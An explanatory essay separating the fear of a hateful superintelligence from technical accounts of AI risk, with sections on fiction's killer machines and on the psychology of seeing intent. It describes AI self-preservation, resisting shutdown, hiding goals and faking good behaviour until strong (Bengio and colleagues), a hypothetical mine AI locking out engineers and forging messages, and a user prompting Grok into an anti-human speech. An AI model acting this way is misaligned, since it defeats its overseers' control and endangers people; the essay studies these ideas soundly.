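# The fear of a superhuman AI that hates humanity, and how it differs from the technical case for AI risk

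## What is feared, and four ways an AI could do harm

People who fear a hostile AI worry that someone will build a machine more intelligent than any human, and that it will come to despise humanity and set out to destroy it out of resentment or contempt, with killing as its goal. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, attributes this fear to anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human. He argues that people imagine AI rising against them because they attribute to it emotions and drives that machines don't have.

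Anyone can now get a chatbot to talk like an AI that hates humanity. In September 2026 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether AIs were going to kill everyone. The first answer was soothing, according to PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026). The user then told Grok to argue against itself and to "be super harsh", and got a speech about "inefficient, emotional parasites". This is no evidence of what Grok would do, since the user asked for that tone. The speech is full of contempt, but the reasons it gives are all about resources: people use up what computers could use, and their survival gets in the way.

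A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild.

An AI's goals are misaligned when they differ from what its makers or users intended. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport as fast as possible. The passenger may arrive covered in vomit even though the car followed its instructions exactly. "Goal" and "want" don't imply feelings here. Torres points out that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target. An AI "wants" something in this sense if it picks its actions by whether they bring that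 thing about.

Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including a stupid or vicious one. He called this the orthogonality thesis. People usually cite it to argue that a clever machine won't necessarily be kind, but it equally implies that the machine won't necessarily be cruel. Hatred of humanity would be one possible final goal among a great many.

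### Four accounts of the harm

Discussions of AI catastrophe mix at least four scenarios: hostility, indifference, misuse and gradual displacement. They differ in who or what wants the harm, what would make it stop, and what anyone could do about it.

In the hostility scenario, the AI wants people to be harmed as an end in itself. Even if people surrendered, made themselves useful or promised never to interfere, it would have the same reason to hurt them as before. The harm stops when someone disables the AI, when its goals change, or when there is nobody left to hurt. The remedy therefore lies mostly in how people build the AI. They would need to find out how such a motive could get into a system, keep it out, and retain an off switch that the AI can't reach.

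With indifference, nobody wants the harm, the machine included. The AI gives human welfare no weight, and people suffer as a means or a side effect. Torres compares this to a building crew that destroys ant colonies to put up a suburb, with nothing against ants. The harm stops if it no longer serves the AI's goal, or if that goal comes to include people. The remedy is to get the goals right while the system is still weak enough to correct, or else not to build it. (Whether mere lack of care is enough for a catastrophe is a separate and disputed matter.)

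Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI that obeys them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the system may work exactly as its designers intended, and that a more obedient AI makes the problem worse. The harm stops when those people stop or somebody stops them. Stopping them requires law, policing, diplomacy, limits on who gets the strongest systems, and systems that refuse some orders.

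This account does include hatred of humanity, but by humans rather than by AI. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine small groups who want everybody dead, some to avenge past genocides, some to end suffering, and some for the feeling of power. The groups use AI to help them rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, wrote in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that "not many people would prefer to destroy the world", since even villains need a world in which to enjoy their profits. That is probably right, but a handful of people would be enough if their tools were good enough.

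In gradual displacement, humans slowly lose influence to AI systems without any person or machine intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) contrasts this with stories of sudden technical leaps or "overtly hostile AI systems", and argues that present trends and incentives could be enough to cause it. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, robots take over most work and become the main buyers of goods as well as the main makers. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and people have neither the money nor the votes to prevent it. Most of them starve without anyone having intended to kill them.

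Displacement involves no single machine that could be switched off or culprit who could be arrested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two scenarios of this kind, describes the outcome they predict as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions stop serving human interests. Stopping it, if that is possible, would require people to regain influence over the economy and the state while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for political remedies: regulation, international coordination, and ways to strengthen human influence.

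Researchers have also grouped the dangers in other ways, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects many of these groupings. One divides the dangers into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Another uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse and displacement have rough counterparts in such lists. Hostility and indifference usually fall into a single category, "rogue AI" or "misalignment", because in both cases a system pursues goals that nobody intended. That category may be adequate for engineers, but it is too broad for examining a fear about an AI's motives.

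Critch and Tsimerman sort cases by intent to kill, which doesn't separate malice from indifference either. In their example of an AI that intends to kill, the machines end up harvesting people for building material and fuel. The killing is deliberate but no more malicious than a slaughterhouse's, so it counts as indifference under the definitions used here.

A real event could also fit more than one of these accounts. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments program "red lines" into fleets of military drones, one border violation sets off the next, and the drones keep fighting as their countries' populations die out. Misuse best describes the start, when humans intend to kill, but by the end no human controls the drones.

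### Instrumental hostility

Instrumental hostility looks so much like hatred that it needs separate treatment. It means fighting people because they stand in the way of some other goal, not out of a desire to harm them. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the underlying distinction. A terminal goal is something one cares about for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something one cares about because it helps with something else. For example, people make plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it.

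Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, suggests why this might be common. It holds that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe how avoiding shutdown could lead to conflict with people. An AI bent on preserving itself would want to be sure that nobody could turn it off. The surest way is to stop depending on people and then take away their means of disabling it. While it was still weaker than them, it would do better to hide its goals and fake good behaviour. People would see deceit, then patience, then attack, a pattern that would look like hatred in a human enemy.

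Suppose an AI runs a copper mine and the owners decide to replace it. It locks the engineers out, forges messages to head office and blocks the road when the owners send someone. Then the owners give up permanently, in a way the AI can rely on. An AI that hates people would still have a reason to attack, because the engineers are still alive, but if it fought only to keep mining copper, it would go back to mining. We can tell the two motives apart in any such story by looking at what happens to people once they are no longer an obstacle.

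The obstacle to an AI might be people's ability to interfere with it or build a rival, which lasts until they are powerless or dead. Bengio and colleagues add that deals between humans tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning, and that no such balance may exist with a sufficiently intelligent AI. Even after a truce, the AI would still be indifferent to people and might destroy a town to mine the copper under it.

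The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A system designed to have no reason to resist shutdown would never start this kind of fight. That design would do much less against real hatred, because the system would still want to harm people.

Here are four invented statements of the sort one might hear in a pub or read under a news story:

- "It has read our whole history and it thinks we deserve to die."
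- "It'll kill anybody who goes near the off switch."
- "The president's drones will hunt down everyone he hates, and they won't get tired."
- "By the time we object, nothing that matters will need us any more."

The first statement describes hostility, because the machine has judged humanity and wants it punished. The second sounds just as murderous, but it covers only people who might switch the machine off. Taken literally, it describes instrumental hostility, which belongs with indifference. The third describes misuse, because all the hatred in it is the president's. The fourth describes gradual displacement. A fifth statement, "AI will wipe us out", fits all four accounts and can't be classified until the speaker explains why AI would do so.

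### "The AI does not hate you"

In the best-known sentence against the idea of a hateful machine, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. He worked at the time for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He circulated a draft of the chapter containing the sentence on 4 June 2006, in an email headed *Two draft papers*. A later draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is dated 31 August 2006.

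The chapter was published two years later in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), with the wording changed slightly to say that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you" (p. 333). People usually quote the draft's wording, as Soares does in *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on why a truly indifferent AI would still destroy life on Earth.

In the chapter, the sentence describes an extreme case. Just before it, Yudkowsky supposes an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. Such an AI does not need robot armies or blackmail. It can rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal, which is fatal for people unless the goal takes account of them. The sentence therefore describes indifference without a fight. A weaker machine, facing people who could still resist, would have reasons for instrumental hostility.

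The same chapter uses "hostile AI" loosely, for any machine that would harm people, whatever its motive. Its conclusion says that nature's indifference "often seems indistinguishable from outright hostility", which may explain the loose usage. Yudkowsky was more careful in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes him as saying that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" (Caplan 2016). His example was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

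### How the disclaimer became standard

In 2014, Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning publicly about AI, Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, and the press was excited. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, responded with *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. One mistake was to think that the case for concern assumes very capable machines will arrive soon. The other was to think that such a machine would suddenly "wake up" and want to wipe people out. He wrote that it "probably won't be malicious" and that this scenario anthropomorphizes AI too much. His worry was that a machine could use all available resources for its goal, whether making paperclips or winning an election, and cause human extinction as a side effect. Muehlhauser also conceded that these points alone don't establish that the threat is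 serious.

Hawking gave his version in October 2015, in a written question-and-answer session on Reddit. A teacher of AI complained of having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class, and asked whether it was naive to dismiss the "evil AI" that the media attributed to Hawking. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill in the project's area. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) reported Hawking's complaint that others had misrepresented his view.

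Both men were correcting admirers and journalists. Two years later Torres made the same point against a sceptic, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had dismissed AI doom partly because he thought computers won't become emotionally evil. Torres replied that "no serious AI expert" worries about an evil superintelligence. That is a sweeping claim from someone involved in the dispute, but some later evidence supports it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from a small group of 12 speakers, that end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. In the study's summary, none of the chains includes hatred as a step. They go from great capability and misaligned goals, through the pursuit of resources and self-preservation, to the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans.

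The disclaimer about malice is now nearly standard. AISafety.info, a volunteer-run reference site, answers the question *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* by calling malevolence "less central than indifference". *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the phrase "not malice, but indifference". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still quotes Hawking's ant analogy and says that a superintelligence "need not have hostile intentions". These newer wordings are easier to defend than Torres's because they say that a catastrophe doesn't require hatred, without ruling out a hostile machine.

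Chatbots use the formula too. After the Grok speech, PJ Media's columnist put the question to ChatGPT, which calmly explained that an AI might harm people "not because it hates us", but because they were obstacles to its objective. It also mentioned ambiguous human instructions. The columnist was not reassured and accused ChatGPT of shifting the blame.

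## Motives given to dangerous machines in fiction

Few of the dangerous machines in the best-known stories hate anyone. More often they defend themselves or take an order further than anyone intended. Even so, writers who correct the fear of a hateful AI often blame films for it.

The earliest dangerous machines in fiction hardly have motives. Talos, a bronze giant in Greek legend, throws boulders at invaders who approach Crete because his job is to guard the island. Cave and Dihal (2018) argue in *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of imagined machines, that the Greeks mostly pictured humanoid machines as fulfilling simple hopes, such as the hope for a servant who always obeys. Suspicion came later, in medieval rumours that scholars such as Roger Bacon had built a bronze head that could answer any question. The tale ended with the head's destruction. Hatred came with Mary Shelley's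 *Frankenstein* (1818), whose creature declares war on the human species after people reject him. He is flesh, not machinery, but Isaac Asimov later named the fear of rebellious machines the "Frankenstein complex".

### Revolt and hatred

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company mass-produces artificial workers, which Čapek called robots after *robota*, a Slavonic word for forced labour. One of the company's scientists alters some of them at the request of Helena, who pities them, and they begin to resent their position. A robot named Radius refuses to work and tells her that he wants no master and would rather rule people. In their manifesto, the rebels order every robot to kill all human beings and then go back to work. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. When he asks why they did it, they reply that anyone who wants to be like people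 must kill and rule, and they tell him to read history.

The robots' motive comes close to hostility, since they kill people who couldn't have hurt them. But they want to gain power as well as to kill, and they let a worker live.

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the supercomputer AM hates humanity. Originally a war machine, it has killed everyone except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture, although they are no longer an obstacle to it. It tells them at length how much it hates them. The narrator explains that people gave AM a mind but nothing to do with it. AM could think, but it couldn't go anywhere or belong anywhere, so it took revenge. When the captives find a way to die, AM turns the last survivor into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself.

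### Self-defence and conflicting orders

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five men on board. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of AI in popular culture, describes HAL as turning into a "murderous psychopath". The film gives HAL an ordinary motive, even if HAL looks like a psychopath. After HAL reports a fault that the two waking astronauts can't find, they go where they think it can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL later tells the survivor, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize, and it says that it is afraid while Bowman is shutting it down.

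Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, adds conflicting orders to HAL's motives. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but mission planners told it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. The strain causes HAL to make errors, which lead to talk of disconnecting it. Because HAL has never slept, it takes disconnection for death. Wilks (2019), in a lecture on the dangers of AI, instead attributes the killings to HAL calculating consequences when it should have followed ethical rules. That explanation fits HAL's line about the mission better than its fear. HAL does not hate the crew in any of these readings.

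Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), has a similar motive on a larger scale. The soldier Kyle Reese explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. Goode therefore gives Skynet's motive as self-preservation. The killer robot it sends back in time has no feelings about its target. Reese warns that the robot can't be bargained with and feels no pity, remorse or fear.

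In *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm human beings for energy while keeping them in a simulation of ordinary life. The rebel leader Morpheus doesn't know which side started the war, but he knows that people blackened the sky to cut the machines off from sunlight. The machines first tried to give their captives a perfect world, and changed the design when the captives rejected it. The one machine in the film that expresses hatred is Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation. He calls humanity a disease, complains of its smell, and says he hates the simulation and wants to get out, but his hatred is not why the machines farm people.

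### Protection and private projects

The machines in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) mean well. These humanoids follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over driving, cooking and everything else in which somebody might get hurt. When a person objects, they put guarding him ahead of obeying him. They perform brain surgery on anyone who stays unhappy, to make him content. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to stop people from destroying themselves in war. He later tries to break the machine that controls them, but they operate on him too, and he wakes up cheerful.

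*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, applies the same idea to a computer that controls nuclear missiles. The United States builds Colossus to prevent war, but it discovers a Soviet counterpart and joins forces with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. At the end, Colossus announces to the world that it has achieved the purpose its makers gave it. It offers peace to people who obey and threatens to kill those who resist. AM would have no reason to make such an offer, because human surrender would give it nothing it wants.

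Wintermute, the main AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), wants to merge with another AI, which the law forbids. It has no plans for humanity, good or bad. It hires and blackmails people to help with the merger, and it kills the police who arrest its hacker. After the merger, the new mind leaves people much as they were and looks for others of its kind.

Two films of 2025 show that the motives haven't changed much. In *Companion*, a man tampers with his robot girlfriend's settings so that she will kill a rich acquaintance whose money he wants. She kills the acquaintance while defending herself against an assault that her owner foresaw, and later kills her owner when he tries to destroy her. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, a rogue AI called the Entity takes control of one country's nuclear weapons after another. It intends to start a nuclear war and survive it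 in a secure data vault. The film explains this plan in detail but barely explains why the Entity wants the war, so an audience can take its motive to be hatred or cold calculation.

| Work | Year | The machine's motive | Account that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | 1920 | Getting rid of masters and taking their place | Hostility, mixed with a bid for power |
| "With Folded Hands" | 1947 | Keeping people from all harm | None exactly |
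| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | 1967 | Revenge on its makers | Hostility |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 1968 | Completing the mission and avoiding disconnection | Indifference (instrumental hostility) |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | 1970 | Preventing war | None exactly; instrumental hostility towards anyone who resists |
| *The Terminator* | 1984 | Self-preservation | Indifference (instrumental hostility) |
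| *Neuromancer* | 1984 | Merging with another AI | Indifference (instrumental hostility) |
| *The Matrix* | 1999 | Energy and survival | Indifference, with one hostile character |
| *Companion* | 2025 | The owner's greed, then self-defence | Misuse, then instrumental hostility |
| *The Final Reckoning* | 2025 | Surviving a war it wants to start, for reasons left vague | Hostility or indifference |

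Hatred is plainly the main motive in one of the ten works, and is part of the motive in *R.U.R.* and perhaps in *The Final Reckoning*. Self-defence is much more common. These ten famous works aren't a representative sample, and a list with more revenge stories would favour hatred instead. Still, HAL and Skynet, two of fiction's most famous killer machines, don't fit the claim that fiction usually gives its machines a hatred of humanity.

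Williamson's humanoids and Colossus don't fit well into any of the four accounts. They give one part of human welfare, either safety or peace, so much weight that nothing else counts, so they aren't indifferent to people. Their goals are still misaligned, because nobody who asked for protection wanted it at the expense of everything else. Gradual displacement is missing from the table. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* comes fairly close to it. People in the story depend on one vast system for everything until it fails, and there is no villain or rebellion.

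Machines without emotion could still seem hateful to audiences. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* describes a recurring film plot in which intelligent robots set out to destroy the human race. It also lists lack of emotion and pursuit of a fixed goal regardless of the consequences as typical traits of fictional robots. A viewer who watches a man-shaped machine hunt a frightened woman through Los Angeles may remember it as malicious, even though the script explicitly describes it as having no feelings.

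### Four hopes and four fears

The largest survey of the subject is Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), which covers 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. According to Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024), Cave and Dihal chose the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or had become classic, and non-fiction such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The works date from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and Cave and Dihal checked their categories against histories of earlier imagined machines.

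This method is a good way to find out what large audiences have absorbed. It is a worse guide to the full range of what writers have imagined, because it favours hits and because a list of robot films overrepresents robots. The results also apply only to the English-speaking West.

Cave and Dihal sort what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, explain how each hope can go wrong:

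- *Immortality and inhumanity.* AI might help people to live far longer through better medicine. In pursuing ever longer life, though, a person might become more machine than human and lose their identity.
- *Ease and obsolescence.* Machines could take over the work that people don't want to do. They could equally take over the work that people need in order to earn a living.
- *Gratification and alienation.* An AI could satisfy every desire, including the desire for a perfect friend. People might then prefer it to one another.
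- *Dominance and uprising.* AI could give its owners power over others through new weapons, which might later turn on the owners.

In each pair, the hope and the fear involve much the same technology, and which one comes true depends on who has control. People who can choose which tasks to hand over to machines enjoy ease, but they may face obsolescence if their employer makes that choice. A military AI provides dominance as long as it obeys. Cave and Dihal call the hopes unstable because whatever would fulfil them also makes the fears possible. A separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at a workshop in 2017, also found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

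Of the four fears, only uprising involves a machine turning against people. Obsolescence and alienation are closer to gradual displacement, since humans bring them about by repeatedly choosing the machine. The hope for dominance looks like misuse to the people being dominated. The survey therefore supports the view that fiction contains a good deal besides murderous robots.

The categories can't show how common hatred is, because "uprising" covers any machine that turns on people, whatever its reason. AM and Colossus would both belong there. The categories are also easy to apply too broadly. Baker finds all four fears in *The Matrix* and again in *Minority Report* (2002), a film about predicting crimes.

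### Why a capable machine could refuse

Cave and Dihal argue that stories of robot revolts persist because of what people want from intelligent machines. In *The automaton chronicles* they describe a desire for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", such as perfect oracles, servants, soldiers and lovers. To do these jobs well, a machine needs intellect and some power to act by itself. A robot soldier that had to wait for instructions before every step would be useless in battle, but one that can judge for itself how to carry out an order can also consider not carrying it out. Dihal makes the same point in the summary of a Cambridge lecture.

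This is a good explanation of why the fear keeps coming back, but it is incomplete as a prediction about real machines, because a machine that can refuse doesn't necessarily have a reason to. A strong chess program could throw away its queen on any move, but it doesn't. Storytellers give the machine a reason that an audience will recognize, such as Radius's resentment or HAL's fear of death. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone would produce neither resentment nor obedience.

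A machine's refusal does not always lead to an attack. In *Her* (2013), an AI companion outgrows the lonely man who loves her and leaves with other AIs. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), tricks a visitor into helping her escape from her maker, then leaves him locked in the building, apparently to die. Goode describes her as indifferent to his fate. She wants to get out and loses interest in him once he has helped her.

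### Why these stories dominate

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) tries to explain why the same few stories about AI remain dominant. The Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced the report with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence after four workshops with more than 150 experts. The report synthesizes their discussions, mostly about Britain and the English-speaking West, and does not claim to be a systematic review. Its explanations are therefore informed opinion, though the main ones are hard to dispute.

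Films repeat the pattern partly because they are expensive and studios approve new ones based on the success of old ones. The report illustrates this with a complaint from Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*. The *Terminator* series had by then been running since 1984, with a sixth film on the way. The report adds that one successful departure from the pattern could become a model for others.

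Frightening futures are easier to make exciting than pleasant ones, because a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. Film and television also need physical characters, and a human actor playing a robot will express human emotions. An opponent with a face and a grievance is much easier to put on screen than a badly chosen goal, which may be why so many of these machines sound as if they have personal motives.

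The third constraint is that women and people of colour have had more trouble getting their stories made and heard. The report partly attributes both the narrow range of plots and the muscular male killers and beautiful female robots that fill them to this. Intelligent machines aren't portrayed as menacing everywhere. The report contrasts the Terminator, the usual image of an intelligent machine in Britain, with Japan's Doraemon, a plump and friendly blue robot cat.

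These stories leave out much of what AI already does to people. The 2018 report mentions bias and error in automated decisions, privacy, the robustness of digital infrastructure, and changes to work that go beyond one robot replacing one worker. These issues have no obvious villain and are harder to dramatize. The report also puts much of what the stories portray decades or even centuries away, but it was written before chatbots built on large language models reached the public.

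According to the report, false fears can misdirect public debate and research money and lead to rules that address the wrong problem. But it also describes a possible benefit of fear. Some workshop participants thought that dread of nuclear power had helped make its engineers careful about safety. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) raises the possibility that stories may also affect the machines more directly, because AI systems learn from text that includes them.

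### Are these stories about machines at all?

Some critics would say it is a mistake to compare the motives of fictional machines with those of real ones, because the stories are about people. Goode notes that critics frequently read tales of robot rebellion as retellings of old myths or as comments on the society that produced them. *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) both came out of the industrial conflicts of their time, and the robots in *R.U.R.* are workers whom their owners treat as equipment. The machine that runs *The Matrix* can stand for an economic system that nobody seems able to stop. According to the Royal Society report, the fear of a more intelligent machine may also reflect colonial history, since colonizers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled.

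The machines' resentment is convincing in stories of slave revolt, but its source undermines those stories as evidence about AI. In *R.U.R.*, Radius resents his masters because Čapek gave him the position and feelings of an exploited worker. Human workers and slaves had grievances without a scientist having to give them any. A real machine wouldn't develop a grievance from working long hours unless it was capable of minding them.

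Goode doesn't think the human meaning rules out the literal one. The same stories also serve as speculation about real technology, and people use them that way when they bring up Skynet in an argument about AI. The parable of class fits some works much better than others. It explains little about Colossus, which nobody oppresses and which carries out the task its builders set. It also explains little about "With Folded Hands", which Williamson wrote just after the Second World War with the atomic bomb in mind. He worried that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run, as Sledge's humanoids do.

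## Why people see intentions in machines

Storytellers give machines motives, but people also see motives in things that have none. To see hatred in a machine, an observer has to treat its behaviour as action, attribute a mind to it, judge that it did harm on purpose, and decide that it wanted the harm. Psychologists have tested the early steps much more thoroughly than the last one.

### From movement to motive

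In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a box with a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. They asked a second group what kind of person the large triangle was, and most described it as aggressive or something similar.

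The shapes have no faces and make no sound, so the viewers had only movement to go on. When one shape moves towards another and the second moves away, it looks like a chase. A chase needs a pursuer who wants something, and a pursuer who keeps bumping into its victim seems angry. The viewers made guesses about triangles that would be reasonable to make about people.

Presumably few of the students believed that a triangle can be angry. Naming a motive is often just the shortest way to describe a pattern of movement. Similarly, someone who says a chatbot "wants" to escape may believe it, or may only be using a handy description.

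### When people see a mind

People anthropomorphize much more at some times than at others. *On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes three conditions to explain this variation. People know far more about humans than about other agents, so they fall back on that knowledge when a thing seems to resemble a person. They also want to understand how other agents behave, and they can explain the behavior by assuming a humanlike motive. Finally, they want company, and some find it in a pet or a gadget.

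In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz describes the second condition as a desire for control, predictability and understanding. If that is right, erratic machines should seem more human than reliable ones. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which people anthropomorphized an agent more when it seemed less predictable, or when they had more to gain from mastering it.

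Chatbots meet all three conditions. They use human language, they often surprise their own makers, and they are available at any hour to people with nobody to talk to. These conditions explain why people see a mind in a chatbot, but not why they would see an enemy. Loneliness in particular should make people see a friend. The idea that the machine hates people must come from something else, such as a half-remembered film or harm the machine has done.

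People also distinguish between kinds of mind. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which 2,399 people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot. The answers fell along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency covers capacities for acting, such as planning and self-control, and experience covers capacities for feeling, such as hunger, fear and joy. Respondents rated the robot above chimpanzees, dogs, babies and frogs on planning, self-control and thought, as Stuart and Kneer point out in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Respondents gave the robot almost no capacity for experience.

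Rage counts as experience in this scheme, so a machine with agency alone could plan a massacre but couldn't be furious with anyone. If people kept to these ratings, they would picture dangerous AI as cold, but they may not. The same participants rated God very high in agency and low in experience, yet *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) lists "wrathful gods" first among its examples of anthropomorphism.

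### The side-effect experiment

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people's judgements about whether someone acted on purpose depend partly on whether the result was bad, and not only on what was in that person's mind. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. About half the people read a version with "help" in place of "harm" throughout.

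The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, but most readers said he intentionally harmed the environment in one and did not intentionally help it in the other. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. He cares only about taking the hill.

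| Experiment | Participants | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was not intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, company | 78 | 82% | 77% |
| Knobe, soldiers | 42 | 77% | 70% |
| German repeat, company | 2,295 | 90.5% | 92.5% |

The German figures come from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which used a random sample of the population. Knobe's samples were small and came from one park, so the German replication is much stronger evidence that the effect is real.

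The cause of the Knobe effect is still disputed. On a scale from 0 to 6, Knobe's participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harm stories and only 1.4 for praise in the help stories. He suggested that this readiness to blame may explain their judgments about intention. Other philosophers think that people infer further attitudes from what the chairman says, for instance that he must be callous. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that a single explanation fits everyone, since some people don't show the effect and its strength varies between social groups.

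### From "on purpose" to "out of hatred"

An AI in the chairman's place might run a group of factories, foresee that their waste heat will kill the people nearby, and be indifferent to whether they die. If people judged it as they judged the chairman, most would say that it killed its neighbours intentionally.

Yudkowsky's line that the AI does not hate you, but can use your atoms for something else, is built much like the chairman's speech. It describes harm done for another purpose, with no interest in the victims. A listener could accept this and still conclude that the machine means to kill people.

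Believing that an AI killed people on purpose is different from believing that it hated them. A dentist knowingly causes pain without wanting the patient to suffer. In ordinary talk, however, "it killed them on purpose" is very close to "it wanted them dead", and a listener who confuses the two will mistake an indifferent AI for a hostile one. The asymmetry in how people judge harm and help would make this worse, since few people would credit the machine with kindness if the factories' waste heat happened to save a freezing town.

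*You Did That on Purpose!*, a 2024 conference paper, tested parts of this tendency by comparing judgments about a human, an android and a humanoid robot. The side-effect asymmetry appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot, and the paper concluded that it matters more as robots become more human-like. The study leaves open whether the asymmetry would be weak for a program in a data centre or strong for one that talks like a person.

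Stuart and Kneer came closer to the question of hatred because they asked about desire. They gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether a dry season made it bad enough to damage people's health. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that Jarvis "wanted to pollute the groundwater".

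People agreed more that Jarvis wanted the pollution when Jarvis knew about it, and the increase was about the same for the robot, the employee and the company. Even so, the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version, meaning that people still leaned towards disagreeing. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, which is closer to Knobe's wording, but they don't give the answers in their results.

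People also seemed to mean it literally when they said that the robot "knew", since they were no more inclined to put the word in quotation marks for the robot than for the employee. But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain had prevented the harm, which suggests that the public does not always readily demonize machines. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a responsible human.

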